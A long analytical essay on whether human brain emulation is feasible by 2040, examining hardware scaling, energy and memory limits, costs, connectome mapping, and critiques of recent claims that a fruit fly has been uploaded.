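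Dennard scaling ended because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor leaks some current even when switched off, and at room temperature the leakage can grow up to tenfold for every 60 millivolts cut from the switching threshold. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that leakage was about 0.01 percent of a chip's switching power when transistor features were 1 micrometre wide and about 10 percent at 0.1 micrometres. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else shrinks and speeds up, the power per square millimetre doubles with each generation.

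Designers responded by holding clock speeds down and adding more processor cores. Intel sold a 3.8 gigahertz desktop chip in 2004. LineShine's processors run at 1.55 gigahertz, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026), and the machine gets its speed from its 13.8 million cores. Using many cores suits a brain simulation reasonably well, because neurons also work in parallel.

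A new transistor shape later reduced leakage by orders of magnitude, but chips still run at about 0.7 volts, and the IRDS projects 0.6 volts in 2037. Because energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, that drop would save only about 27 percent.

Memory on the processor has nearly stopped shrinking too. Each bit usually takes six transistors that must balance one another, and unavoidable differences between very small transistors can upset that balance. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC used a cell of about 0.021 square micrometres in its 5-nanometre process and kept the same size in a main version of its 3-nanometre process, although the logic circuits became much denser. At that size, the 900 terabytes needed for 100 trillion simple synapses would cover about 150 square metres of silicon, or more than 180,000 chips the size of an H100 filled entirely with memory. A brain model therefore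 has to keep most of its synapses in separate memory chips, which are slower to access.

### How much of the growth came from spending

AI supercomputers have become faster at a rate that resembles the best years of Moore's law. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected data on about 500 of them and found that the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. Both the number of chips in each machine and the performance of each chip grew 1.6-fold a year.

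Most of this growth came from higher spending. Hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year and power use 2.0-fold. For every tenfold increase in speed, owners spent about five times as much on hardware and used almost six times as much power, while performance per dollar only doubled. In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, a US government computer that cost about $200 million and needed 13 megawatts. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts. Colossus was 57 times as fast as Summit, cost 35 times as much and needed 23 times the power. The cost figures are rough, and Pilz and colleagues note that public projects often get discounts, which would exaggerate the increase in cost.

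Companies can keep buying larger machines for a while. If the same trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors supply. The building and its electrical equipment would add about $90 billion. Pilz and colleagues think companies could plausibly obtain the chips and the money but expect difficulty finding that much power in one place.

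The trend cannot continue to 2040. If power use doubled every year from 300 megawatts, after fifteen years it would reach about 10,000 gigawatts, nearly three times the world's present average electricity use. If cost grew 1.9-fold a year from $7 billion, it would exceed $100 trillion over the same period, roughly the world's annual economic output. A forecast that extends the 2.5-fold rate to 2040 assumes spending on this scale.

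Growth in the computing power of AI machines showed no sign of slowing by late 2026. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* gives Epoch AI's estimate that the two largest AI sites together have the computing power of 2.1 million H100s, an average of more than a million each. Pilz and colleagues' trend implied 500,000 for June 2026 and a million for June 2027. If the two counts are comparable, AI machines are ahead of that trend.

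By contrast, scientific supercomputers are now improving slowly. TOP500 (2026), which ranks them twice a year, reported in November that the top ten hadn't changed since June and that only 27 of the 500 machines were new, the fewest ever. According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, their combined speed rose 4.4 percent in six months. That is about 9 percent a year. The speed of the fastest machine on the list grew 1.45-fold a year between 1994 and 2023, but it only doubled in the four years after June 2022, from Frontier's 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second to LineShine's 2.2 × 10¹⁸.

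Participation in the list is voluntary and most company machines aren't on it, so it doesn't show that chips have stopped improving. ITPro attributes the lack of new systems to AI companies buying up processors and memory. This matters for brain emulation because neuroscientists mostly use public machines. El Capitan, the fastest public machine known to Pilz and colleagues, had 22 percent of Colossus's performance.

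### Physical limits on energy

Energy efficiency can improve without bigger power stations, so its limits matter more for 2040 than the recent growth in machine size. Ho and colleagues cite findings that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. Pilz and colleagues' rate of 1.34-fold a year means doubling about every 2.4 years.

The most basic limit is Landauer's minimum of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit. A practical transistor needs more, because random heat would otherwise flip it too often. Ho and colleagues allow between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. They also estimate how many transistors must switch for one operation on 4-bit numbers. A bare multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 10 percent switch at a time, so at least 30 must switch. Control circuits could raise that number to 3,000.

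Wires also use energy, because every signal has to charge a wire. The energy needed is proportional to the wire's length, its capacitance per centimetre and the voltage squared. Wire capacitance has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007, so smaller chips save energy mainly by having shorter wires.

Ho and colleagues combine the two costs to estimate a limit of about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule for CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips. Multiplying numbers four times as long takes about 16 times the energy, so the limit for 16-bit operations is about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, so efficiency could improve about 200-fold. If it improves 1.34-fold a year, chips would reach the limit about 18 years after the H100, or around 2040.

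This estimate is uncertain by a factor of five (one standard deviation), so the remaining improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. If only a 40-fold improvement remains, progress at the present rate would stop around 2035.

The industry roadmap, the IRDS, projects much less improvement than physics allows. If wires shorten in line with its gate spacing and the voltage falls to 0.6 volts, each wire will use about 42 percent less energy by 2037. That would make chips 1.7 times as efficient, whereas continuing the past trend for 14 years would make them 60 times as efficient. Nearly all the difference would have to come from better design, such as simplifying control circuits or moving less data.

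Better design may not help every program equally. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 uses roughly ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier would. Some of the extra circuits make the chip flexible, so removing them to speed up AI may take away something a brain model needs.

Their limit does not apply to reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy used in switching, or to processors that calculate inside the memory. Either could do better, but conventional hardware keeps processor and memory separate, so the second would not count as conventional.

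### The memory wall

A processor can only work on data it has received. For about 30 years, calculation speed has grown much faster than the speed of memory or of the links between chips, and engineers call this growing gap the memory wall. Memory capacity has also lagged behind calculation speed. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that El Capitan calculates about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004 but has only 540 times as much memory.

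The TOP500 organisers publish a second test, HPCG, that shows the effect. It solves equations whose numbers are mostly zero, so the machine has to fetch a lot of data and does little with each piece. TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) lists El Capitan at 17.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 1 percent of its speed in the main ranking. LineShine now leads HPCG with 22 × 10¹⁵, also 1 percent of its main-ranking speed. CerebroSim used a similar share of the same machine's speed, for much the same reason.

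The HPCG record has risen by less than 40 percent in six years, from the 16 × 10¹⁵ operations per second that Japan's Fugaku reached in 2020. In the main ranking, LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku. Someone who waited those six years to run a spiking network might have gained surprisingly little.

Fetching data also takes most of the energy. Ho and colleagues give about 150 femtojoules for one 16-bit operation and about 5 picojoules, 33 times as much, for reading one bit from ordinary memory. If 10¹⁴ spikes reach synapses each second, and each spike requires 10 operations and a 9-byte read for the synapse's address and strength, the arithmetic would take about 150 watts and the reading about 36,000 watts. A real supercomputer uses far more than either, partly because its circuits draw power while idle.

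### Fourteen years of growth

Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak calculation speed has grown about 3-fold, memory bandwidth (how fast data can move in and out of memory) 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. If that rate continued, peak calculation speed would grow about 2,200-fold (3⁷) over the seven two-year periods from 2026 to 2040. The table compares this growth with the slower rates that Pilz and colleagues give for chips in general at a fixed numerical precision.

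| What improves | Growth per two years | Growth by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak calculation | 3.0-fold | About 2,200-fold |
| Calculation with 16-bit numbers | 1.9-fold | About 91-fold |
| Calculation with 32-bit numbers | 1.6-fold | About 32-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6-fold | About 27-fold |
| Links between chips | 1.4-fold | About 11-fold |

The 2,200-fold figure is a poor guide for brain simulation. Part of the growth behind it probably came from chips switching to numbers with fewer bits, which a brain model can't always use. Even if calculation became 2,200 times faster, a simulation limited by memory access would run only about 27 times faster.

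LineShine must do about 15 operations for every byte it reads from its fastest memory to keep its processors busy. If calculation speed improved 2,200-fold and memory speed 27-fold, a similar machine in 2040 would have to do about 1,200 operations per byte. A program that does an eighth of an operation per byte would then use 0.01 percent of the machine's advertised speed, compared with 0.8 percent today.

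Simulations of detailed neurons are, in principle, less limited by memory speed. A program can load a neuron's voltages and ion channel data into fast on-chip memory and do thousands of operations on them before moving to the next neuron. The mouse cortex model still ran at less than 2 percent of its computer's peak performance, which suggests that software does not yet make full use of the hardware.

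Links between chips are improving the most slowly, but their raw capacity may already be sufficient. Each LineShine node can send 1.6 trillion bits per second, according to Feng and colleagues, so the whole machine can send about 3.6 × 10¹⁶. That is nine times the most pessimistic estimate of the traffic in a human brain model. Message delay is the harder problem. One hop across LineShine's network takes about a microsecond, so a real-time simulation with steps of a tenth of a millisecond has room for fewer than 100 hops per step, because the calculation must fit into the same step.

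If no single site had enough electricity, an emulation could in principle run in real time with different brain areas in data centres tens of kilometres apart, because signals between areas of a real brain are slow. The shortest delay between areas in the Jülich group's macaque model is a millisecond, in which light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre. If the emulation ran 1,000 times faster than a person, light would travel only about 200 metres during the equivalent delay.

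### What AI chips can do for a brain model

AI chips get much of their speed from using short numbers. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, but that is often enough for a trained language model. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* describes Lux, a new US government machine that can do 0.317 × 10¹⁸ operations per second with 64-bit numbers and 40 × 10¹⁸, about 126 times as many, with 4-bit numbers.

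A model neuron's voltage needs finer steps than 4 bits can provide. Suppose the voltage ranges over 20 millivolts and the program stores it in 4 bits, so that neighbouring values are about 1.3 millivolts apart. A neuron that is 10 millivolts above rest might leak 0.1 millivolts in a tenth of a millisecond. The program would round this change to zero, so the neuron would never leak. The neuron's equations therefore need more bits, although synapse strengths may not.

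The fastest circuits in AI chips are also built only to multiply large blocks of numbers, so they are poorly suited to simulating spikes, which arrive at scattered synapses and don't form such blocks. LineShine has no separate AI chips and runs a standard test only 3.6 times faster with lower-precision numbers, but this didn't hamper CerebroSim much.

AI chips still help in two ways. They come with a lot of fast memory, because AI models need it too. Lux, which ranks only 14th among the world's supercomputers, has 1,100 terabytes, just enough for the 900 terabytes that simple synapses would take. AI chips can also work with synapse strengths stored in one byte instead of four. That would cut the 900 terabytes to 600, with each synapse's address still taking five bytes.

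The other possibility is to change the model to suit the chip. Beniaguev, Segev and London trained artificial networks to predict the spikes of a detailed neuron model. If one trained network could stand in for millions of neurons of the same type, the chip could process them together in large blocks, which could make AI hardware very useful for emulation. But nobody has shown that a whole brain built from such networks would behave correctly, and critics could question whether it still counted as an emulation.

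### What comes within reach, and at what price

The El Capitan supercomputer is a convenient baseline for estimating cost. It does about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, at about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule, and cost about $600 million. If a brain simulation reaches 1 percent of its machine's speed, as CerebroSim roughly did, the machine must be 100 times as fast as the model requires.

The table shows the power and hardware cost of running each model in real time in 2040. Under continued growth, computers do 60 times as much computation per watt and 47 times as much per dollar, in line with Pilz and colleagues' rates. Under slowing growth, both measures double every five years, a 7-fold improvement. Under stalled growth, hardware gets no better than El Capitan.

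| Model | Stalled | Slowing | Continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neurons (4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | 7 MW, $130 million | 1 MW, $19 million | 0.1 MW, $3 million |
| Five compartments per neuron (5 × 10¹⁷) | 820 MW, $17 billion | 120 MW, $2.4 billion | 14 MW, $350 million |
| Cortex only, 600 compartments per neuron (10¹⁹) | 16 GW, $330 billion | 2.3 GW, $47 billion | 270 MW, $7 billion |
| A compartment for every synapse (10²²) | 16,000 GW, $330 trillion | 2,300 GW, $47 trillion | 270 GW, $7 trillion |

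(MW is megawatts and GW is gigawatts. The costs leave out buildings, at about $10 billion per gigawatt, and electricity.)

These figures are rough, and those for continued growth are probably too low. They assume that a brain model still gets 1 percent of the machine's speed in 2040, but the memory wall would reduce that share if calculation speed continued to grow faster than memory speed. The cheapest machine in the table would also need 900 terabytes of memory, which might well cost more than its processors.

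A brain emulation that uses simple neuron models is affordable even if hardware stops improving. In that case, modelling each neuron as five compartments would take a machine about as large as those AI companies are building now. If hardware improves at a slowing rate, a machine for this five-compartment emulation would cost four times as much as El Capitan. If improvement doesn't slow, a national laboratory could buy one from its normal budget.

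Whether full dendrites can be simulated depends much more on hardware progress. If progress stalls, simulating the human cortex with 600 compartments per neuron would take more power than Pilz and colleagues project for the largest AI machine of 2030. If progress slows, the simulation would cost $47 billion, about as much as a very large AI project, plus about $2 billion a year for electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A company might spend that on a product, but it's hard to imagine a science agency doing so, since the whole Human Brain Project received €607 million.

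Even with continued growth, simulating a compartment for every synapse in real time is out of reach. It might be possible at a hundredth of normal speed, on a machine that would need about 2.7 gigawatts and cost $70 billion. Simulating the brain's chemistry in real time would take 10²⁵ FLOP/s by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate, 1,000 times as much computing power as simulating the compartments in real time. In 2040 that would require about 80 times the world's present electricity supply, unless most of the chemistry needed only occasional updates.

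The builders also have to find the right settings. Testing a million versions of the whole brain for an hour each would take one real-time machine 114 years. Finishing within a year would take 114 machines, which with five-compartment neurons would cost a total of about $40 billion under continued growth and more than $270 billion under slowing growth. Testing small pieces of brain first would cost far less, but the builders would need good recordings to compare them with.

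Fourteen more years of steady progress would cut the electricity needed to run a given model by a factor of about 60. Replacing five compartments per neuron with one for every synapse would increase it by a factor of about 20,000. Experiments showing which details a model can safely leave out could therefore save more computing power than any chip improvement engineers now expect by 2040.

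## Whether a brain can be measured well enough to copy

Even with unlimited computing power, emulating a brain would require detailed data about it. Zanichelli and colleagues think the lack of good experimental data holds brain models back more than hardware or algorithms do. They compare today's recordings to a few minutes of blurry black-and-white film showing about one percent of a scene, whereas neuroscientists would like a library of hour-long colour films.

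They also want funders to pay for more data, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues reached a similar one in a separate review. Zhang's team proposes judging a brain model by how much biological information constrains its neurons rather than by its number of neurons.

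A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and a single GPU can simulate a nervous system of that size. If computing power were the main barrier to brain emulation, somebody should have emulated a fly by now.

| What a copy needs | How researchers measure it | How far they have got |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Microscope images of thin slices or swollen tissue | Whole worms and flies, but only a cubic millimetre of mouse or human cortex |
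| Synaptic strengths | Direct recording, or an estimate from synapse size | Small samples of a few kinds of synapse |
| Cell types and molecules | Gene activity and protein labels | Many cell types, but few molecules mapped alongside wiring |
| Activity | Electrodes and glowing indicator proteins | About 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain, about 1 percent of a mouse's |
| Learning rules | Recording the same synapse before and after it changes | A few kinds of synapse, mostly under artificial conditions |

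Researchers can map a brain's wiring and molecules after death, when nothing moves and they can take as long as they like, but they can observe activity and learning only in living tissue.

### Mapping the wiring

Nearly all of today's synapse-level connectomes come from electron microscopes. Technicians preserve a brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from one slice to the next. The slices have to be this thin because some axons are less than 100 nanometres wide. At 30 nanometres per slice, a human brain 140 millimetres across would produce about 4.7 million slices.

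The largest densely reconstructed mouse sample is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe a cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than a millionth of the brain. Researchers identified about 16,000 neurons in it but had fully checked only 104.

This checking, called proofreading, is necessary because the software sometimes loses an axon partway along or joins two neurons into one. A single break near the cell body can cut a neuron off from thousands of its synapses. According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years. Human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole mapping project could take 17 years.

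Schons now thinks a mouse connectome is possible for $100 million in about five years, because of three recent advances.

In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a polymer that swells in water. An ordinary light microscope can't separate points closer than about 250 nanometres. But if the tissue becomes 20 times larger in every direction, points that were 20 nanometres apart are then 400 nanometres apart, and the microscope can separate them. Light microscopes are cheaper than electron microscopes, and the method also preserves labels attached to particular proteins, so the images can show molecules as well as wiring. This expansion would increase a human brain's volume 8,000-fold, to about ten cubic metres of gel, so technicians would have to expand it in pieces.

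The second advance is protein barcodes, developed by the nonprofit research organisation E11 Bio. Viruses carry genes into the neurons, each neuron makes a random combination of marker proteins, and coloured antibodies stain the proteins. When the software loses track of an axon in damaged tissue, it can look for the same combination of colours on the other side. Twenty proteins, each present or absent, give about a million combinations, which is far too few to label every human neuron uniquely but enough to distinguish most neighbours. Only living neurons can make the proteins, so a human donor would need to receive the viruses throughout the brain before death.

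The third is PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google Research that automates much of the tracing and proofreading. Such software checks which fragments in the images could belong together and rejects combinations that don't look like a neuron, such as one with two cell bodies. Schons says PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10¹¹ cubic micrometres, so proofreading one would take about 7.4 million hours. If those are hours of computer time, a thousand copies of the program could finish in ten months. If a person paid $25 an hour has to work alongside each copy, wages alone would be about $186 million, almost twice Schons's total.

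Zanichelli and colleagues are less optimistic and expect proofreading with the latest software to cost about as much as imaging. At the Wellcome Trust's imaging price, that implies $400–600 million for a mouse brain.

### The price of a human connectome

The original worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on larval zebrafish cost about $100. Zanichelli and colleagues extrapolate this trend to about $1 per neuron by 2030. They also include budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one, or about $14 and $1.16 per neuron.

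| Price per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 (recent zebrafish work) | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $14 (the $1 billion mouse budget) | $1 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| $1.40 (Schons's mouse estimate) | $100 million | $120 billion |
| $1 (projected for 2030) | $70 million | $86 billion |

The projection for 2030 is very optimistic. The price took about 40 years to fall 165-fold, and it would now have to fall another 100-fold in about four years.

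Pricing by the neuron also underestimates the cost of measuring a human brain, because human neurons are more spread out. Imaging at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce about 1 exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of data for a mouse brain and 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes for a human one. The human brain therefore has at least 2,000 times as much tissue to scan but only about 1,200 times as many neurons. Scaling Schons's $100 million for a mouse brain by the amount of tissue gives $200–280 billion for a human brain. At the Wellcome Trust's prices, imaging alone would cost $400–840 billion, and it would require at least 40,000 electron microscopes running for five years.

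Storage is an easier problem. AI-based compression has shrunk such images by as much as 128-fold, which would reduce the data for a human brain to about 16 to 22 exabytes.

Mapping a human connectome would therefore be an enormous industrial project, but no known law of physics prevents it. Dead tissue can be imaged slowly, and thousands of microscopes can work on different pieces at once. The money would buy a map of one person's wiring at the moment of death, though, and a much smaller animal gives some idea of how far wiring alone goes toward an emulation.

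### A worm with a known wiring diagram

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. In 1986, John White and colleagues published a map of its wiring after 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing axons by hand. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. Researchers have since mapped about ten more worms, but forty years after the first map, nobody has produced an emulation of the worm that researchers in the field accept.

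The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, a collaborative project launched in 2011. Its simulated worm crawls, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel only from the nervous system to the body, so the worm can't sense its surroundings. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm added basic sensing and reproduced the animal's zigzag movement. A real worm can also learn to avoid a smell it associates with harm, sleep, and change its search pattern when food runs out.

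The worm's wiring diagram omits much of what determines the worm's behaviour, including the electrical properties of its cells. Researchers have measured only a small subset of the ion channels, so OpenWorm borrowed values from other species. Many of the worm's neurons also vary their signals smoothly instead of firing spikes, so a standard spiking model may not fit them.

Worm neurons also communicate without synapses. They release more than 300 kinds of neuropeptide, small protein-like molecules that can drift to cells with no direct connection to the sender. To measure how much this matters, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time while they watched the others. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about a quarter of all those possible, and found that signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring.

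Recordings of the worm's neural activity are incomplete too. No large dataset covers 90 percent of its neurons. One of the best covers about 150 neurons in the head, measured less than twice a second in 16-minute sessions. Its total of about 1,000 minutes comes from roughly 60 worms, and even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses.

The worm's case supports the claim that a lack of data is the main barrier, but more data of the same kind won't be enough, because a dozen more wiring diagrams would reveal little about what the neuropeptides do. A supporter of emulation can fairly add that the effort so far has been small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goals of brain emulation, and most of them don't work on worms.

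### What fly models got right

Fly models have done surprisingly well with little more than wiring. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fruit fly's brain with about 125,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 50 million synapses. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and the sending neuron's likely neurotransmitter determined whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. All the neurons otherwise had the same electrical properties.

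The team then activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and noted which others fired. These included neurons that make a fly extend its feeding tube. Experiments on living flies confirmed many of the model's predictions, including some about how tastes interact and how a fly cleans its antennae. Shiu and colleagues counted 91 percent of the predictions they tested as correct, while Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* gives 95 percent. Either figure is impressive for such a simple model, but it covers a chosen set of predictions about feeding and grooming, not the fly's behaviour in general.

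Feeding and grooming are also favourable cases, because fairly short chains of neurons lead from the sense organ to the movement. The model's neurons are silent until someone activates them, whereas a real fly's brain is always active. The model also leaves out neuropeptides and learning, so it can't represent the difference between a hungry fly and a full one or store an association between a smell and a shock.

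Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, also in 2024, modeled how flies see movement. They knew how the cells were wired but not the cells' properties. Their model had about 45,000 neurons of 64 types, and they assumed that all neurons of a type behave alike, which left only 734 unknown values. They set these values by training the model to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies.

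The trained network correctly predicted which cells respond to light, which respond to darkness and which prefer movement in a particular direction, when checked against 26 earlier studies. This is strong evidence that wiring can reveal a lot about function when researchers also know what a circuit is for. However, different training runs produced different values, and some of the networks got the direction preferences of certain cells wrong.

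It will be hard to do the same for a human brain. A fly's eye repeats almost the same small circuit more than 700 times, so a few hundred values describe tens of thousands of cells. The human cortex is much less repetitive, and nobody could specify a task for training the circuits behind a person's sense of humour.

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, rubbing its front legs together and drinking from a bowl. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". He also called it "a real uploaded animal" and said nobody knew what its experience was, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026).

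Eon connected a brain model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual body that Swiss engineers had built. The brain model was based on one that Shiu's team had already published. Shiu is a senior scientist at Eon and also co-wrote the 2025 survey with Zanichelli. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the new part was the link between brain and body, and that Eon hadn't released that link.

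Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more cautious than the chief executive's statements. It described the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress" and credited the published research the team had used.

The connection to the body is the weakest part of the claim. The wiring map behind the brain model stops at the neck, but the neurons that directly drive a fly's legs are further down, in its nerve cord. So something other than the copied brain had to turn its commands into steps. If that part can already generate a walking motion, the video shows little about whether the brain model is right.

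Another team demonstrated this problem two weeks later by connecting a network based on a worm's wiring to a virtual fly's body. In their preprint, *The digital sphinx*, they put a trainable network between the two and rewarded it for producing a fly's leg movements. The worm's network then made the fly walk, although a worm has no legs. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* presents the result as a warning about using deep learning in biological models. Eon says its fly's behaviours come from the copied brain's own activity. A simple check would be to scramble that brain's connections and see whether the fly still walked and fed.

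Other specialists also rejected the claim. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a company needs more than a video to support a claim to have done something many fly neuroscientists thought was decades away. Even Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, complained of "Science by Press Release" in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* and called for agreed definitions and measures of success.

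The same thing happened on a smaller scale that autumn, after researchers released a new connectome of a male fly. It includes the nerve cord and has about 166,700 neurons, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Fruit fly brain AI is real*. Hobbyists soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most didn't form a complete loop from sensation to movement. The virtual fly playing Beat Saber had trained so heavily on one music track that it couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw.

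Eon's fly is useful engineering, and the complete male connectome should make the next version more convincing. But nobody has yet shown that a copied fly brain can behave like a fly, without relying heavily on a trained controller, in situations its builders didn't choose.

### From structure to function

Researchers with a wiring diagram of a human brain would still have to work out how each neuron and synapse behaves from its shape and molecules. This is called the structure-to-function problem, and it is harder for a human brain than for the worm. The alternative, recording every neuron in action, looks impossible in a mammal.

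The best recordings of a mouse cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1 percent of its brain, and are too slow to separate individual spikes. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can image only the outer layers clearly. Electrodes reach deeper and detect every spike, but they take up space. The shank of a Neuropixels probe, the most widely used modern type, has a volume of about 0.017 cubic millimetres. Even if each probe recorded 1,000 neurons, recording a whole human brain would take 86 million of them, and their shanks would together take up about as much space as the brain.

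Recording isn't improving fast enough either. Zanichelli and colleagues say that data acquisition has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, going from a million neurons to 86 billion would take about 70 years. They also estimate that the data rate of neural recordings has grown about 100-fold since 2008, and at that pace it would still take more than 40 years.

Even recording everything might not be enough, because different settings can produce the same activity. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together and raise the voltage of neuron C by 10 units. The synapse from A might contribute 9 units and the one from B 1, or each might contribute 5. Observation alone can't distinguish these cases, but activating A by itself can. The survey therefore recommends more experiments that interfere with neurons, as Randi's did.

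Real circuits have the same ambiguity on a much larger scale. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that controls a crustacean's stomach. Hundreds of thousands of versions, some with very different settings, produced a rhythm like the real animal's. These versions might react differently to a drug or a change in temperature, so a model fitted only to normal activity could fail when conditions changed.

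Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied whether a connectome determines a network's activity, using artificial networks for which they knew the correct answers. The connectome alone was often not enough, but adding recordings from a small subset of neurons could be. If real brains are similar, builders could record a sample of neurons and use the wiring to infer the activity of the rest.

The size of a synapse is also related to its strength. In 2021, Simone Holler and colleagues recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses with an electron microscope. They found that strength increased roughly linearly with size. This helps emulation because a scan of a dead brain can provide an estimate of synaptic strength. But the team tested only a small number of connections, all between cells of one kind. Size also isn't enough to predict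 how a synapse responds to a rapid burst of spikes, because that response depends partly on the synapse's molecules.

Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to solve the problem first in small animals, by recording an animal's brain activity in detail and then mapping the wiring and molecules of that same brain. Researchers could train a program to predict each neuron's behaviour from its structure, and later use it on mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues think a project to emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost a few hundred million dollars at most.

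The larval zebrafish is a good candidate because it is small and almost transparent. ZAPBench, a benchmark published in 2025, uses a two-hour recording of more than 70,000 neurons in one fish while it responded to moving patterns and other images. Programs receive a short stretch of the recording and must predict each neuron's activity over roughly the next 30 seconds. The first programs did better than simple guesses, such as each neuron's average activity, but their predictions could still improve considerably.

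ZAPBench measures how well a program predicts activity in a fish's brain, and a program could score well without containing anything like the fish's neurons. The recording has only about one frame per second, so it can't be used to test predictions of spike timing. ZAPBench will be most useful for emulation once researchers finish mapping the wiring of the same fish, because they can then measure how much a connectome improves the predictions.

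Even perfect rules for zebrafish might not work for people. Human cortical neurons have larger dendrites and different mixtures of ion channels, so builders would at least need to check the rules on living human brain tissue, which surgeons sometimes remove when treating epilepsy.

### Why learning rules are the hardest part

A synapse's strength doesn't reveal its learning rule. To find the rule, an experimenter has to measure a living synapse's strength, control or record the activity of both neurons, and then measure the strength again. Neuromodulators can change the result, so the experimenter has to track those too.

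Synapses also don't all change strength by the same rule. The order in which the two neurons spike matters at many synapses, but at some in the hippocampus, one strong electrical event in the receiving neuron can strengthen inputs that were active several seconds earlier or later. In the cerebellum, activity that would strengthen a typical cortical synapse can weaken it instead. Slower processes adjust all of a neuron's synapses together so that the neuron doesn't become too active or fall silent.

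Errors in a learning rule also accumulate, unlike most errors in measuring a synapse's strength. If a rule strengthens a synapse by an extra 0.1 percent every waking hour, the synapse will be about 60 percent too strong after a month of 16-hour days. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might seem normal in its first conversation and then gradually lose its memories or develop seizures. Its builders would have to run it for weeks to discover the mistake.

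Brain models can sometimes learn realistically with approximate learning rules. Technology Networks' *Computational Model of the Brain Matches Animals in Learning* describes a model from Dartmouth College, MIT and Stony Brook that learned to sort patterns of dots into two categories. Its designers built it from known biology and didn't train it on animal data, yet its progress was almost as erratic as that of animals on the same task. So a generic emulation might be able to learn before neuroscientists know all the exact rules. But many different rules could produce a similar learning curve on one simple task, and a person has to keep learning for decades without losing earlier skills such as speech.

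### Predicting recordings instead of copying wiring

Another way around the problem is to model brain activity without measuring individual neurons. On 2 November 2026, Stanford University launched the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which will train a large AI model to predict human brain activity. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team hopes to collect about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford wouldn't disclose the amount. *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reported that, as of 11 November, the team was still waiting for ethical approval to recruit participants.

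The participants will do similar tasks in two kinds of scanner. A powerful MRI machine locates brain activity to within about a millimetre but is slow. A wearable helmet detects the magnetic fields that neurons produce and can follow them millisecond by millisecond, but it is poor at locating their source. In the first experiments, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, remember details and describe what they experienced.

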